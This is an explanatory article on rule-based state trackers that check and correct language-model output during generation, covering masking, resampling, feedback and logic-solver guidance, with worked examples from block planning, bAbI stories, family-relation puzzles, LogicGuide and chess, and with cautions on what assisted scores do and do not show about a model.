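# Tracking state outside a language model to correct its output during generation

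## How a separate program can follow and correct a text as it is written

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software around the model draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a special end marker. Nothing in this procedure checks the text. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou et al., 2025) points out that code written this way often looks plausible but breaks the rules it was meant to follow.

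Much text describes a situation that changes. Characters in a story walk from room to room, a program creates variables and then uses them, and a robot's plan lists objects to move. The situation at a given point is the *state*, and a sentence that makes sense in one state can be nonsense in another. A language model keeps no explicit record of the state. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked inside models that were reading about objects being put somewhere, moved and removed. They found that the models gathered the relevant information in parallel at the last token, once the question was clear, rather than updating the state token by token. The models' internal mechanism for removing an object was fragile, and the researchers used it to predict several kinds of error that then appeared in the models' answers.

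One remedy is a *state tracker*, a rule-based program that runs beside the model and keeps an explicit record of the situation the text has described so far. While the model is still writing, other software can use that record to block a word, discard a sentence, insert a correction or slightly adjust the model's probabilities.

### Replaying the text

The tracker must first find the steps in the *partial output*, the text written so far, using a component called the *state extractor*. Simple pattern matching is enough for text in a fixed format, but free-flowing text is harder. To handle it, *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks reasoning models while they reason, starts a side copy of the same model and prompts it to list the values needed.

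Next comes the *replay*: the tracker applies the extracted steps, in order, to a known starting state. Write $s_0$ for the starting state, $a_1, \dots, a_k$ for the steps, and $T$ for the rule that turns a state and a step into the next state. Then

$$s_k = T(s_{k-1}, a_k)$$

and the current state is, by definition, the $s_k$ at which this computation arrives. If the extractor misses a step or misreads one, $s_k$ is wrong and so is any correction that relies on it. Bhat and colleagues attach this condition to their own guarantee: an answer from their system satisfies every rule, errors of extraction aside.

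Blocksworld, a toy problem that planning researchers have used for decades, illustrates the replay. A hand moves blocks one at a time. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) gives the rules in plain English. The hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty, the block is on the table and the block is clear, meaning that nothing sits on top of it. Taking a block off another block is a separate action, "unstack", which also requires an empty hand and a clear block. *Text2World* (2025) has the same rules in a formal planning language, where each action has a list of preconditions and a list of effects, and $T$ requires the effects.

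Suppose blocks A, B and C all start on the table and the model has written "pick up A, stack A on B". After the first step, the hand holds A. After the second, A is on B, A is clear, B is no longer clear, C is still on the table and the hand is empty. From this state, the tracker can compute that the only legal next moves are to unstack A from B or pick up C.

"Pick up B" was legal before the model wrote anything but is illegal now, and a grammar for well-formed text cannot catch that change. A grammar can require every line to consist of a known action followed by the name of a known block, but "pick up B" meets that requirement at any point in any plan. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026), a method for generating plans for embodied agents, gives household examples of the same error, such as placing an object before grasping it or opening a container that is already open. Nagy and colleagues make the general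 point that a context-free grammar (the usual kind for describing the syntax of a programming language) cannot express many of the properties worth enforcing in programs, including type safety.

A very small world is a partial exception. Three blocks and a hand have only 22 possible states, so a programmer could write a grammar with separate rules for each one. That grammar would in effect be a state tracker. The method is impractical for larger worlds, since ten blocks have more than 100 million states.

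Once the tracker has the state, a *verifier* can check what the model has written against a rule and report the result as satisfied, violated or not yet known. The third result is unavoidable with unfinished text. For example, a rule that a hotel booking must match the customer's dates can't be applied until the booking has dates. The system then intervenes or leaves the text alone, the model continues writing, and the new text goes back to the tracker. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (Koo, Liu and He, 2024) reduces the token-level version of this loop to three operations: list the valid next tokens from the current state of the constraint, penalise all others, and use the chosen token to update the state.

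### Four ways to intervene

*Masking* is the strictest intervention. It sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add to one again. Let $h$ be the prompt together with the partial output, $\pi(z \mid h)$ the model's probability for the next token $z$, and $A(h)$ the set of permitted tokens. The distribution after masking is

$$q(z \mid h) = \frac{\pi(z \mid h)\,\mathbf{1}[z \in A(h)]}{\alpha(h)}, \qquad \alpha(h) = \sum_{a \in A(h)} \pi(a \mid h)$$

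where $\mathbf{1}[z \in A(h)]$ equals 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other. The normalising constant $\alpha(h)$ is the total probability that the model gave to permitted continuations before anyone interfered, and Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call it the *feasible mass*. In practice the software works on the raw scores from which the model's probabilities come. XGrammar's *Constrained Decoding*, the documentation of a widely used library, describes setting the scores of forbidden tokens to minus infinity, which turns into a probability of exactly zero.

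In the earlier blocks example, A is on B, C is on the table and the hand is empty. Here each move counts as a single unit, and the model's assumed probabilities are as follows.

| Next move | Model's probability | Legal? | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up B | 0.60 | No, A is on top of it | 0 |
| Unstack A from B | 0.25 | Yes | 0.625 |
| Pick up C | 0.15 | Yes | 0.375 |

The feasible mass is 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40, and dividing the two legal probabilities by it gives 0.625 and 0.375. (Real systems mask tokens and not whole moves, which can distort these proportions: if the model writes "pick up" before it names the block, picking up C ends up with 0.75.)

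In *rejecting and resampling*, the model proposes some text, a separate program checks it, and the model draws again if the check fails. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) describes this for single tokens in program code, where the system keeps a token only if the program so far can still be completed into a well-typed one. The unit can also be a sentence or a whole document, and its size strongly affects how many attempts are needed. If the model gives legal moves a total probability of 0.40 at every step, redrawing one move at a time takes an average of 2.5 attempts per move, or 25 for a plan of ten moves. Redrawing the whole plan whenever it contains an illegal move takes an average of about 9,500 plans.

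Neither masking nor redrawing single tokens gives the model an explanation. Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generative Compilation* that a model under masking never learns why a token was unacceptable and cannot go back to repair what it wrote earlier, even when the mistake lies there. Their alternative is *text feedback*, in which the system stops the model mid-text, adds a message to its context and lets it revise or continue. In the blocks example, the message might read "B is not clear, because A is on top of it". Feedback also works with models that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface, where they cannot change the next-token probabilities. However, the model may read the message and pick up B anyway, so to guarantee a valid text, the system must also check the revision and refuse to return it if it fails.

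*Steering* makes some outputs more likely and others less likely without forbidding any. One form, *guidance*, computes what the model would predict if it had extra information, such as a written description of the current state, and shifts the next-token distribution toward that prediction. Another, *activation steering*, alters the numbers inside the network as it runs. Either can make illegal moves rarer, but neither rules them out, and a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long text. Even if steering cut the probability of an illegal move from 0.60 to 0.05 at each step, about 40% of ten-step plans would still contain one.

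### What a checker can promise

A checker is *sound* if it catches every violation of the rules it covers. As Nagy and colleagues and Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues use the term, it is *complete* if it never rejects a partial text that could still be continued into one that obeys the rules. A checker can easily have one property without the other. For example, a tracker that forbade all unstacking would be sound, since it would let no illegal move through. It would not be complete, because it would also reject the legal move of lifting A off B.

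Authors use terms such as "completeness" in different senses. Bhat and colleagues use it to mean that every rule in a written policy has a verifier that encodes it. Verifiers that are complete in this sense may still block things they should allow.

Soundness is a stricter requirement for unfinished text than it seems, because of *dead ends*, which are partial outputs that break no rule yet but cannot be completed into an acceptable result. Suppose the task is to get C on top of A within two moves. The solution is to pick up C and stack it on A. If the model begins by unstacking A, it has made a legal move but can no longer succeed with the one move left. A tracker that checks only whether the next move is legal will allow this. In the example above, its masking even raises the probability of that first move from 0.25 to 0.625.

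To be sound, a checker for partial outputs must determine whether any acceptable completion exists, which no program can decide in every case if the rules are rich enough. Nagy and colleagues show that even if the checker accepts some partial outputs that have no acceptable completion, every result obeys the rules as long as the system also runs a reliable check on the finished text before returning it. The system may still waste work on those partial outputs, and sometimes it returns no answer. An incomplete checker rejects some partial outputs that could have led to good answers, and a check at the end cannot recover those answers.

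### Whose score it is

Suppose the feasible mass were 0.40 at every step of a ten-step plan. The *bare model*, generating without help, would write a fully legal plan with probability 0.40 to the tenth power, which is about once in 10,000 attempts. The *assisted system*, meaning the same model with the tracker and its mask, would write a legal plan every time. (A legal plan, that is. It could spend all ten moves picking C up and putting it down again.)

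A paper could truthfully report that second figure as 100 percent legality, but the figure gives no information about the model, including whether it understands which moves are legal. The score would still be 100 percent with a much worse model, one with a feasible mass of 0.01, or with a random number generator that picks uniformly among all moves. Scores for reaching the goal depend partly on the model, because its preferences among the legal moves still affect the result, but they too measure the combination of model and program.

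A claim about the model's own reasoning therefore needs further evidence, such as a run of the same model with the tracker switched off. It also helps to log the feasible mass at each step or the *intervention rate*, the share of steps that the tracker changed. In the example, that rate is 0.60 if the system redraws illegal moves and counts each step that needed a redraw. Reporting it beside the perfect score would show readers that the score depended heavily on the tracker.

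Reddy and colleagues observe that feasible mass is often low for reasons unrelated to the problem. For example, a system that requires a rigid data format forces the text to open with a curly bracket, even when the model was about to begin with "Ok". The model may have the solution and still give the bracket almost no probability. Low feasible mass shows that the model would have written something else, but someone still has to check whether that would have been wrong.

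The software around a model also affects its score on ordinary benchmarks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models on one agent benchmark through each of the four scaffolds that came with it, a scaffold being the program that prompts a model and carries out its actions. Changing only the scaffold moved the same model's score by as much as 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also changed the ranking, with GPT-4o tying with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one scaffold and coming last under another. Each combination of model and scaffold was tested on only 15 tasks, so the largest shift amounts to four tasks and its exact size is unreliable. But the scores shifted even though these scaffolds, unlike a state tracker, were not designed to correct the models' mistakes.

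### How well models track state without help

This matters mainly because current models do lose track of state. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 400 single steps from 167 simulated software environments, such as a fund management system or a login service. For each step, the model received the full current state, the action and the code that carries out the action. It had to predict the software's reply and every change to the stored data. The correct answers came from running the code.

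The models correctly predicted the resulting state on 99 to 100 percent of steps that left the state unchanged, but on 10 to 23 percent of steps that changed it. Turning on the models' reasoning modes hardly helped, as they then scored between 19 and about 25 percent on the steps that changed the state.

The gap is real, but the upper figure overstates the models' ability, because a program that always answered "nothing changes" would also score 100 percent on the state-preserving steps. That program would score 25 percent on the whole benchmark, compared with 32.5 to 42.3 percent for the seven models without reasoning. Many of the models did predict no change when a step called for five or more changes.

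The lower figure, in turn, is harsh because scoring requires an exact match. One login step set five fields, including a timestamp from the computer's clock at execution. Qwen3.5 identified all five but lost the point because its guess at the time, which it could not have worked out by reasoning, was off by 34 seconds. However, such fields appear in only 23 to 28 percent of the failures on steps with three or more changes, so they cannot account for most of the errors. Some errors are plain mistakes, as when DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected a request to complete a task on the grounds that it was already complete, although the state in its prompt listed it as in progress.

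Liu and colleagues also built a larger set with 100 steps for each number of changes. Accuracy on this set was 53 to 81 percent for steps with one change, 22 to 39 percent for two and 1 to 6 percent for five, but rose to between 6 and 24 percent for seven. In the original set, the successes on steps with many changes were mostly repetitive updates, such as blocking a run of consecutive dates in a calendar.

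The more worrying result for anyone considering a tracker is that, with five changes to make, GLM-5 predicted the software's reply correctly 90 percent of the time but the new state just 2 percent of the time. A reader who saw only the reply would have had no reason to suspect that the state was wrong.

EnvSimBench tests single steps and supplies the state, but over a long text a model also has to remember the state. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 30 models on inputs from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. It separated recall, where the answer appears in the text, from state tracking, where the model has to compute the answer by applying a series of changes. Models with near-perfect recall differed widely at tracking, and got much worse at it as the input grew. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) found that four newer models, Claude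 Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two GPT-6 models, did well on the easier classes of tracking problem. On the harder classes, their accuracy fell to the level of guessing once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

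## Stories checked against a small model of the world

Nye, Tessler and colleagues (2021) built an early and complete version of this loop in *Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*. They borrowed the idea from psychology that people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking and a slower, deliberate one that can overrule it. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, generated the quick proposals, and a short Python program checked them.

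The first test used bAbI, a collection of 20 toy question-answering tasks from 2015. In the second task, people walk between rooms and pick up or put down objects, and each story ends by asking where an object is. GPT-3 receives ten example stories and writes the next sentence of a new one. A separate call to GPT-3 then acts as the state extractor. Its prompt names three commands (pickup, drop and go) and gives eight worked examples, such as converting "Kevin put down the pie there" to drop(Kevin, pie).

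The Python program compares the command with its record of the story so far. If the command is possible, the system adds the sentence to the story and the program updates the record. Otherwise, GPT-3 generates a new sentence. For example, suppose Daniel has gone to the garden and grabbed the apple, and GPT-3 then generates a sentence in which Mary drops the apple. The parser produces drop(Mary, apple), but the record shows that Daniel has the apple, so the system rejects the sentence.

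### The rules, and one story line by line

Nye and colleagues call the program a minimal world model. It has fewer than 200 lines of code and enforces only a few rules:

- A person or an object can be in only one place at a time.
- Only one person can hold an object at a time.
- A person cannot go to a room they are already in.
- A person cannot pick up an object that is in another room.

The commands also change the program's record. Picking up an object adds it to the person's inventory, and going somewhere moves the person and everything they carry. The program allows an action when information is missing, so it blocks a pickup because of distance only if the record places the object somewhere other than where the person is.

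The table lists, in order, GPT-3's sentences from one of the published stories, with the commands and results that the rules imply.

| Proposed sentence | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| John went to the bedroom. | go(John, bedroom) | Accepted |
| John picked up the apple there. | pickup(John, apple) | Accepted: the apple had no recorded location |
| Mary took the apple there. | pickup(Mary, apple) | Rejected: John is holding the apple |
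| Mary travelled to the office. | go(Mary, office) | Accepted |
| Daniel went back to the garden. | go(Daniel, garden) | Accepted |
| Mary went to the bedroom. | go(Mary, bedroom) | Accepted |
| John went to the bedroom. | go(John, bedroom) | Rejected: John is already there |
| Sandra went to the bedroom. | go(Sandra, bedroom) | Accepted |
| Sandra travelled to the office. | go(Sandra, office) | Accepted |
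| Mary went back to the office. | go(Mary, office) | Accepted |

The checked story ends with the apple in the bedroom, which is right because John has it and never leaves the room. The unchecked version keeps the two bad sentences and puts the apple in the office. Mary ends up in the office, so that ending would make sense if she had taken the apple. One impossible sentence near the start was therefore enough to change the ending.

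The program checks only what the parser passes on. Daniel "went back" to the garden, although the story had never placed him there. The command go(Daniel, garden) drops the word "back", so the program can't detect the problem. Daniel could have been in the garden before the story began, so this isn't quite a contradiction, but the program would also miss a real contradiction that depended on a dropped word.

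Two rejected sentences out of ten was a low rate for this experiment. Nye and colleagues generated 50 stories, and every one needed at least one new sample. The program rejected 53.1 percent of all proposed sentences, so GPT-3 wrote about 2.1 sentences for each one accepted. If every proposal had the same chance of rejection, GPT-3 would write an eight-sentence story without a rejection about once in 430 attempts.

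The finished stories don't show how often GPT-3 went wrong, just as the perfect legality score in the blocks example gave no information about the model. We know this rate only because the researchers counted the rejections.

### Who answered the questions

Nye and colleagues also tested question answering on 200 held-out bAbI stories. GPT-3 alone answered 29.0 percent correctly. In a second setup, GPT-3 wrote ten candidates and a neural inference model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, picked the best. This scored 32.5 percent, a gain of seven questions that could easily be chance. GPT-3 with the world model scored 100 percent.

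In that third arrangement, however, GPT-3 only translated each sentence of the story into a command and the final question into a query such as queryObjLoc(apple). The Python program, not GPT-3, answered the question by carrying out the commands and looking up the location. The system also did not reject or resample anything, because the stories were already written. The 100 percent result therefore shows that GPT-3 could translate simple, repetitive sentences into three commands well enough for the program to find every answer, but not that GPT-3 had become better at following where the apple was.

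*Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) tested a newer version of GPT-3 on the same bAbI task. The model scored 60.8 percent with a few examples in the prompt and 72.2 percent when it also wrote out its reasoning. When a logic solver tracked the state, the score was again 100 percent. The prompts differed from the 2021 ones, so the comparison is rough, but the model's unassisted score had about doubled, while the assisted score was already at its maximum.

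All these GPT-3 figures are now out of date. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar found in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) that GPT-4 and Llama 3 could track state in three simple tasks, especially when they reasoned in writing. Models from the previous generation could do the first steps but often failed after a certain number of steps.

### Family stories and human judges

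The sentences in bAbI come from a generator, so Nye and colleagues also tried CLUTRR, a dataset of short stories about families with sentences written by people. GPT-3 was too unreliable as the writer here and often returned nothing, so they replaced it with BART, a smaller model they trained further on CLUTRR stories. They kept GPT-3 as the parser.

The world model for this test is a set of logical rules about kinship. A solver called Z3 checks whether all the statements in a story can be true together. In one example, Antonio is Robert's brother and Elsie is Robert's daughter. BART then proposes a sentence that makes Antonio Elsie's younger brother. Under one rule, any sibling of a person's child is also that person's child, so Antonio must be Robert's child. But Robert is Antonio's sibling, so by the same rule Robert is his own child. Another rule forbids anyone from being their own ancestor,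 so the system rejects the sentence.

The rules ignore gender, and the code treats "aunt" and "uncle" as the same relation, so a sentence calling Antonio Elsie's aunt would pass. The program doesn't record friendships. The rules can also be too strict, because they treat a spouse's child as one's own and forbid a child's parent from also being that child's aunt or uncle. If a widower in a story married his late wife's sister, the program would reject a sentence that called her his children's aunt. Nye and colleagues warn that strict rules may do harm when they encode culture as well as logic, but add that explicit rules are easier to find and correct.

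To find out whether the rejections made sense to people, the researchers recruited 101 participants online and excluded 21 for failing an instruction quiz, missing filler questions or finishing too quickly. Each participant completed 20 to 26 trials, reading the start of a story and choosing which of two continuations made more sense. One was a sentence rejected by the checker, which was either the world model or a neural inference model. The other was the first replacement that the checker accepted. Some participants saw openings from the dataset, and others saw openings that the system had mostly written itself.

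| Checker | Opening | Stories with no detected error, without and with checking | Share of choices for the accepted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | From the dataset | 60% and 96.1% | 84% |
| World model | Mostly generated | 36.4% and 93.5% | 79% |
| Neural inference model | From the dataset | 57.1% and 100% | 51% |
| Neural inference model | Mostly generated | 40.2% and 94.8% | 58% |

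The third column is not a fair comparison of the two checkers, because it counts a story as free of errors if the checker that filtered it found none. The neural checker scores at least as high as the world model in that column. Scores fall below 100 percent where ten attempts at a sentence did not produce an acceptable one. People clearly preferred the sentences that the world model accepted. They showed no clear preference for those that the neural checker accepted, and the 95 percent intervals for both of its results include 50 percent.

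Every trial involved a sentence that the checker had rejected, so the 84 percent figure measures how often people agreed with the checker's rejections. It does not measure how much complete stories improved, and the study did not search the accepted sentences for errors that the rules had missed.

Natural sentences are also harder to parse. Yang and colleagues tested their system on 400 questions from a corrected version of CLUTRR, and it answered 363 correctly. They traced 21 of the failures to GPT-3's parsing and 16 to mistakes in the dataset. In one case, two children asked their mother whether they could play in the pool, and GPT-3 recorded one child as the other's mother. A similar mistake in a story checker would put a false fact in its record.

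### Instructions on a grid

The last experiment in the 2021 paper applied the method to gSCAN, a benchmark in which an agent on a grid must follow commands such as "walk to the big square". A small neural network predicts a sequence of actions and, separately, the square where the target is. The checker replays the actions on a simulated grid and accepts them if the agent passes through the predicted square and stays on the grid. Otherwise, the network draws another sequence, up to 50 times. The predicted square can be wrong, and the method relies on it being easier to predict than the whole route.

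With 5,000 training examples, 2.5 percent of those available, checking raised accuracy on the randomly chosen test set from 57.2 to 74.7 percent. With 20,000 examples, the gain was smaller, from 88.6 to 95.2 percent.

Checking hardly helped on some of the harder test sets. On commands that required a new direction of travel, accuracy went from 0.0 to 0.01 percent. Resampling can find a correct route only if the network sometimes proposes one. Accuracy stayed at zero on commands with an adverb that the network had seen in a single training example, and here the check was also too narrow. Pulling something "hesitantly" in gSCAN means pausing after each pull, and the check could not detect missing pauses because a route without them goes through the same squares.

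Yang and colleagues later reported 100 percent on samples of 1,000 commands from each gSCAN test set, and they listed the 2021 scores beside their own. But their language model only parsed the command, and a logic solver with hand-written rules worked out the actions, while the network in the 2021 system had to produce the actions itself. Yang and colleagues are more convincing when they object that the 2021 world models were Python code written for one task each and hard to reuse. Their own rules carry over between tasks, although people still had to write them.

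### Longer stories and newer models

A bAbI story is only a few lines long, but current models can write thousands of words. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave a range of systems, mostly from 2025, 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used OpenAI's o4-mini to look for contradictions. GPT-5 with reasoning had 0.11 detected errors per 10,000 words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.52, and the weakest system had 3.66. The number of errors grew roughly in line with story length. On average, a contradiction about geography appeared almost a third of the story's length after the fact it contradicted.

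These rates are probably too low, since the researchers' automatic checker found only 550 of the 1,000 errors they planted in 200 stories. Two professional web novelists found only 171, so careful reading is not an easy substitute for the checker. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) likewise found that models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini were poor at noticing plot holes, and that almost every model tested did about as well as guessing on stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words.

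*ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the 2021 loop to stories of this length. The system writes one scene at a time and keeps a record of events, characters and unresolved plot threads. For each scene, it works out what must be true beforehand, what must change and what must not happen, so nobody has to write rules for each story in advance. If a scene fails the check, the language model rewrites the offending sentences. The system updates the record only after it accepts a scene.

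This cut the detected errors in DeepSeek-V4-Flash's stories from 1.07 to 0.13 per 10,000 words when the stories were at least 3,000 words long, and from 0.66 to 0.33 when they were at least 12,000 words long. Each figure comes from only 20 stories, so the first drop is from roughly ten errors to one. o4-mini again judged the stories. The smallest model, GPT-5.4-nano, had no detected errors in its 3,000-word stories even without help.

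The extra checking used 3 to 13 times as many tokens per story, depending on the model. GPT-5 worked with the system on 3,000-word stories, but not reliably on stories of 6,000 or 12,000 words. When the checker reported many violations, GPT-5 sometimes left the errors in place, or fixed them but missed the required length.

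## Logical reasoning limited to steps a solver accepts

In the story experiments, GPT-3 wrote a sentence before a program decided whether to keep it. In logical reasoning, the program can also go first. A theorem prover can list every conclusion that follows from the premises in one step, and the model can choose from the list. Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues did this with LogicGuide, a tool they first described in a 2023 preprint and then in *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2024).

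LogicGuide is one example of a *guide*, a function that takes the strings the model has already written under the tool's control and returns the set of strings it may write next. If $S$ is the set of all strings, $S^*$ the set of finite sequences of strings and $\mathcal{P}(S)$ the collection of all subsets of $S$, then a guide is a function

$$g : S^* \to \mathcal{P}(S)$$

The model reasons in unrestricted English until it calls $g$ by writing a pair of opening square brackets. The decoding software then computes the set $g(s_1, \dots, s_k)$, where $s_1, \dots, s_k$ are the earlier bracketed strings, and masks every token that does not lead to a member of that set. The restriction ends after the closing brackets.

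This arrangement makes the state much easier to extract. The tracker doesn't have to interpret English sentences, because the model writes the relevant steps in a formal notation and marks where they are.

### One deduction, step by step

One of the published examples comes from ProofWriter, a dataset of small reasoning problems with randomly generated rules. The premises include these three:

- The mouse visits the tiger.
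- If something visits the tiger, then it visits the mouse.
- If something visits the mouse, then it is blue.

The question is whether the mouse is green. GPT-3.5 Turbo first restates the premises and adds a formal version of each in brackets. The first becomes `axiom: (visits mouse tiger)` and the second `axiom: (visits 'x tiger) -> (visits 'x mouse)`, where `'x` stands for anything. At this stage, the guide enforces only correct notation. The model also records the goal, `(green mouse)`.

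When the model then opens a block that starts with `infer`, LogicGuide gets a list of valid one-step conclusions from Peano, a theorem-proving program. The model generates one of them, and Peano adds it to the known facts and uses it when producing the next list.

| Newest fact | What now follows | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| `(visits mouse tiger)` | `(visits mouse mouse)` | The inference, then "The mouse visits itself." |
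| `(visits mouse mouse)` | `(blue mouse)` | The inference, then "The mouse is blue." |
| `(blue mouse)` | `(green mouse)`, with the help of another premise | The inference, then "The mouse is green." |

The full problem had at least a dozen premises, so the real lists may have contained other conclusions. The model chose among them according to its own probabilities.

### What the prover certifies

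Peano guarantees only that each bracketed inference follows from the axioms the model wrote down. If the model leaves out a "not" while translating a premise, Peano will still accept inferences that follow from the mistranslated premise.

Guided models formally derived a wrong answer in only 1.6 percent of solutions. A bad translation was more likely to block the proof. In one problem, LLaMA 13B, a small model from Meta, wrote "the dog sees the cat" once as a relation between two animals, `(sees dog cat)`, and once as a property of the dog, `(sees-the-cat dog)`. The prover treats these as unrelated facts, so a conclusion in one form could not satisfy a rule that used the other.

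When nothing more can be inferred, LogicGuide makes the model write "nothing" in the brackets. The models then declined to answer in 78 percent of cases, although no example in their prompts showed this. Without the guide, they usually guessed and presented the guess as a conclusion. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo ever declined without the guide, in 9 percent of its answers.

The text outside the brackets is not guaranteed to be correct either. In one case, GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly derived from the problem's odd rules that Sam, a snake, was a sheep. It then wrote that this contradicted Sam being a snake, and stopped.

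The prover does not check whether an inference is useful, so the model can make one valid inference after another and never reach the goal. Poesia and colleagues list this as one of their two main kinds of failure, along with bad translation. Pointless steps do fairly little harm in deduction, because a new conclusion never makes an old one unavailable. They take up space, but the model can still reach the answer unless it runs out of room.

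Later systems address pointless steps. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) uses a solver to decide which reasoning steps to reward during a model's training. A valid step counts as novel only if it depends on the premises, does more than restate one of them, and does not already follow from the steps accepted so far. *SymStep* (2026) has the model state one deduction at a time, and a solver either accepts it or reports the exact contradiction. A second version also gives a hint after each accepted step, naming the undecided item with the fewest possible values left.

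That hint was the main source of the improvement. With it, the system solved 97 percent of ZebraLogicBench, a set of logic-grid puzzles, compared with 0 percent for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. But checking alone was enough on some tasks. On analytical reasoning questions from a law-school admission test, the version without hints scored 100 percent, compared with 87 percent for ordinary reasoning.

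### Accuracy and believable conclusions

Poesia and colleagues tested LogicGuide on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 13B, all long superseded. Besides ProofWriter, they used PrOntoQA, whose problems come in three versions. The rules agree with common sense in one, contradict it in another ("Every composite number is prime") and use made-up words in the third ("Every wumpus is feisty"). Solutions take one to five steps. The prompts included four worked examples for the unguided models and two for the guided ones, because formal notation makes the examples longer.

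With the guide, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were nearly perfect on PrOntoQA, and on ProofWriter they went from about chance (50 percent) to 80 percent. LLaMA 13B gained between 10 and 20 points on the two versions of PrOntoQA where common sense doesn't help. LLaMA did worse with the guide on ProofWriter, where its translations were more often inconsistent, and on the common-sense version of PrOntoQA, where it could already get the answer without reasoning.

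The researchers also wrote 60 new problems about which actions a set of instructions permits, requires or forbids, such as changes to a shared calendar. Accuracy rose from 61.6 to 80.0 percent for GPT-3 and from 66.7 to 78.3 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The gain for GPT-3.5 Turbo is only seven problems, so it could be due to chance.

As in the bAbI test, these scores depend mainly on the model's translation, because a solver could do the rest alone, as Poesia and colleagues acknowledge. The notation rules helped with the translation too. Without them, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote malformed formulas in 11.5 percent of 400 problems, with stray brackets or a relation that took two arguments in one place and one in another.

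The guide also reduced a bias that people share, the influence of beliefs on logical judgement, which psychologists call a *content effect*. For example, someone might accept the argument that some librarians are happy people, some happy people are healthy people, and so some librarians are healthy people, because the conclusion is believable. But the conclusion doesn't follow, since the happy librarians and the healthy happy people might be different people.

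On a dataset of arguments like this one, the unguided models tended to call an argument valid whenever its conclusion was believable. They scored near chance on those arguments, with GPT-3.5 Turbo slightly better at 60 percent. With LogicGuide, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were nearly perfect whether the conclusions were believable, unbelievable or nonsense. LLaMA 13B rose from near chance to between 60 and 77 percent. Its remaining errors included reading "some X are Y" as "X implies Y".

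GPT-4 without the guide had the same weakness in a milder form. It scored at or near 100 percent on five-step PrOntoQA problems that agreed with common sense, but 89 percent on those that contradicted it. The guide probably helps because a model translating one sentence at a time has little reason to consider whether the conclusion is plausible. By the time the conclusion appears, the prover has already determined whether it follows.

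### Training on certified reasoning

In a method called STaR (the Self-Taught Reasoner), a model solves problems with written reasoning, and researchers train it further on the solutions that reached the right answer. The method relies on right answers usually coming from good reasoning. But on true-or-false questions, a guess is right about half the time, so the training set ends up with many solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

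Poesia and colleagues trained LLaMA 13B for two rounds on solutions to 200 PrOntoQA problems. Training on unguided solutions with correct answers did not meaningfully improve accuracy. Training on guided solutions with correct answers raised accuracy from 72 to 80 percent after one round, although some of these solutions still ended in a lucky guess after a few valid steps. Accuracy reached 86 percent when the researchers kept only solutions whose answers the prover had certified.

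The researchers separately tested whether training could improve the model's reasoning with the guide switched off. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 120 correct solutions to ProofWriter and PrOntoQA problems that needed at least three steps. They then tested it on ReClor, a set of four-way multiple-choice questions from exams for law and business schools. These questions use so much ordinary language that they are hard to formalise. The model answered without LogicGuide and never tried to use its notation.

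| Training | Accuracy on ReClor, without the guide |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 52.5% |
| 120 correct solutions written without LogicGuide | 58.3% |
| 120 correct solutions written with LogicGuide | 65% |

A gain remained after the guide was removed, and the right way to measure it is to compare the last row with the middle one. Training on solved logic problems accounts for 5.8 points, and using guided solutions added another 6.7. The three models ranked in a broadly similar way on six legal tasks about whether a dispute meets the conditions for a US federal court to hear it.

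This result is better evidence of the model's own ability than any score obtained with the prover running, but it shows the effect of training. Using LogicGuide during generation does not change the model. The model improved because it was trained on better reasoning, which the prover helped to produce.

### Legal moves and sound proofs

LogicGuide restricts only the text the model puts in brackets. Ma and Hu (2025), in *Logically Constrained Decoding*, apply the same kind of mask to whole chess moves and whole lines of a proof. They start from ordinary grammar-based masking, in which a parser tracks what syntax allows next, and replace the parser with a program that tracks the chessboard or the statements proved so far. At each token, the program works out which legal moves or proof steps are still possible given the characters already written.

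The experiments used nine open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Phi, Llama and Ministral families. In chess, each model played 20 games against the program Stockfish at each of five strength levels, with and without the mask.

| How the game ended | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| The model made an illegal move | 897 | 0 |
| The model was checkmated | 3 | 898 |
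| Draw | 0 | 2 |

Without the mask, the models lasted about five moves on average. With it, they played to the end but won none of the 900 games. The mask removed every illegal move, but the models remained just as bad at choosing among legal ones.

The figure of 897 overstates how often the models misunderstood the board. Ma and Hu counted a move as legal only if the model wrote it in standard chess notation, so a sensible move in the wrong format also ended the game. The models also had to write each move immediately. They might have played better with room to reason first, since *CRANE* (2025), a method that alternates free reasoning with constrained passages, improved accuracy on symbolic reasoning tests by up to 10 percentage points over other methods.

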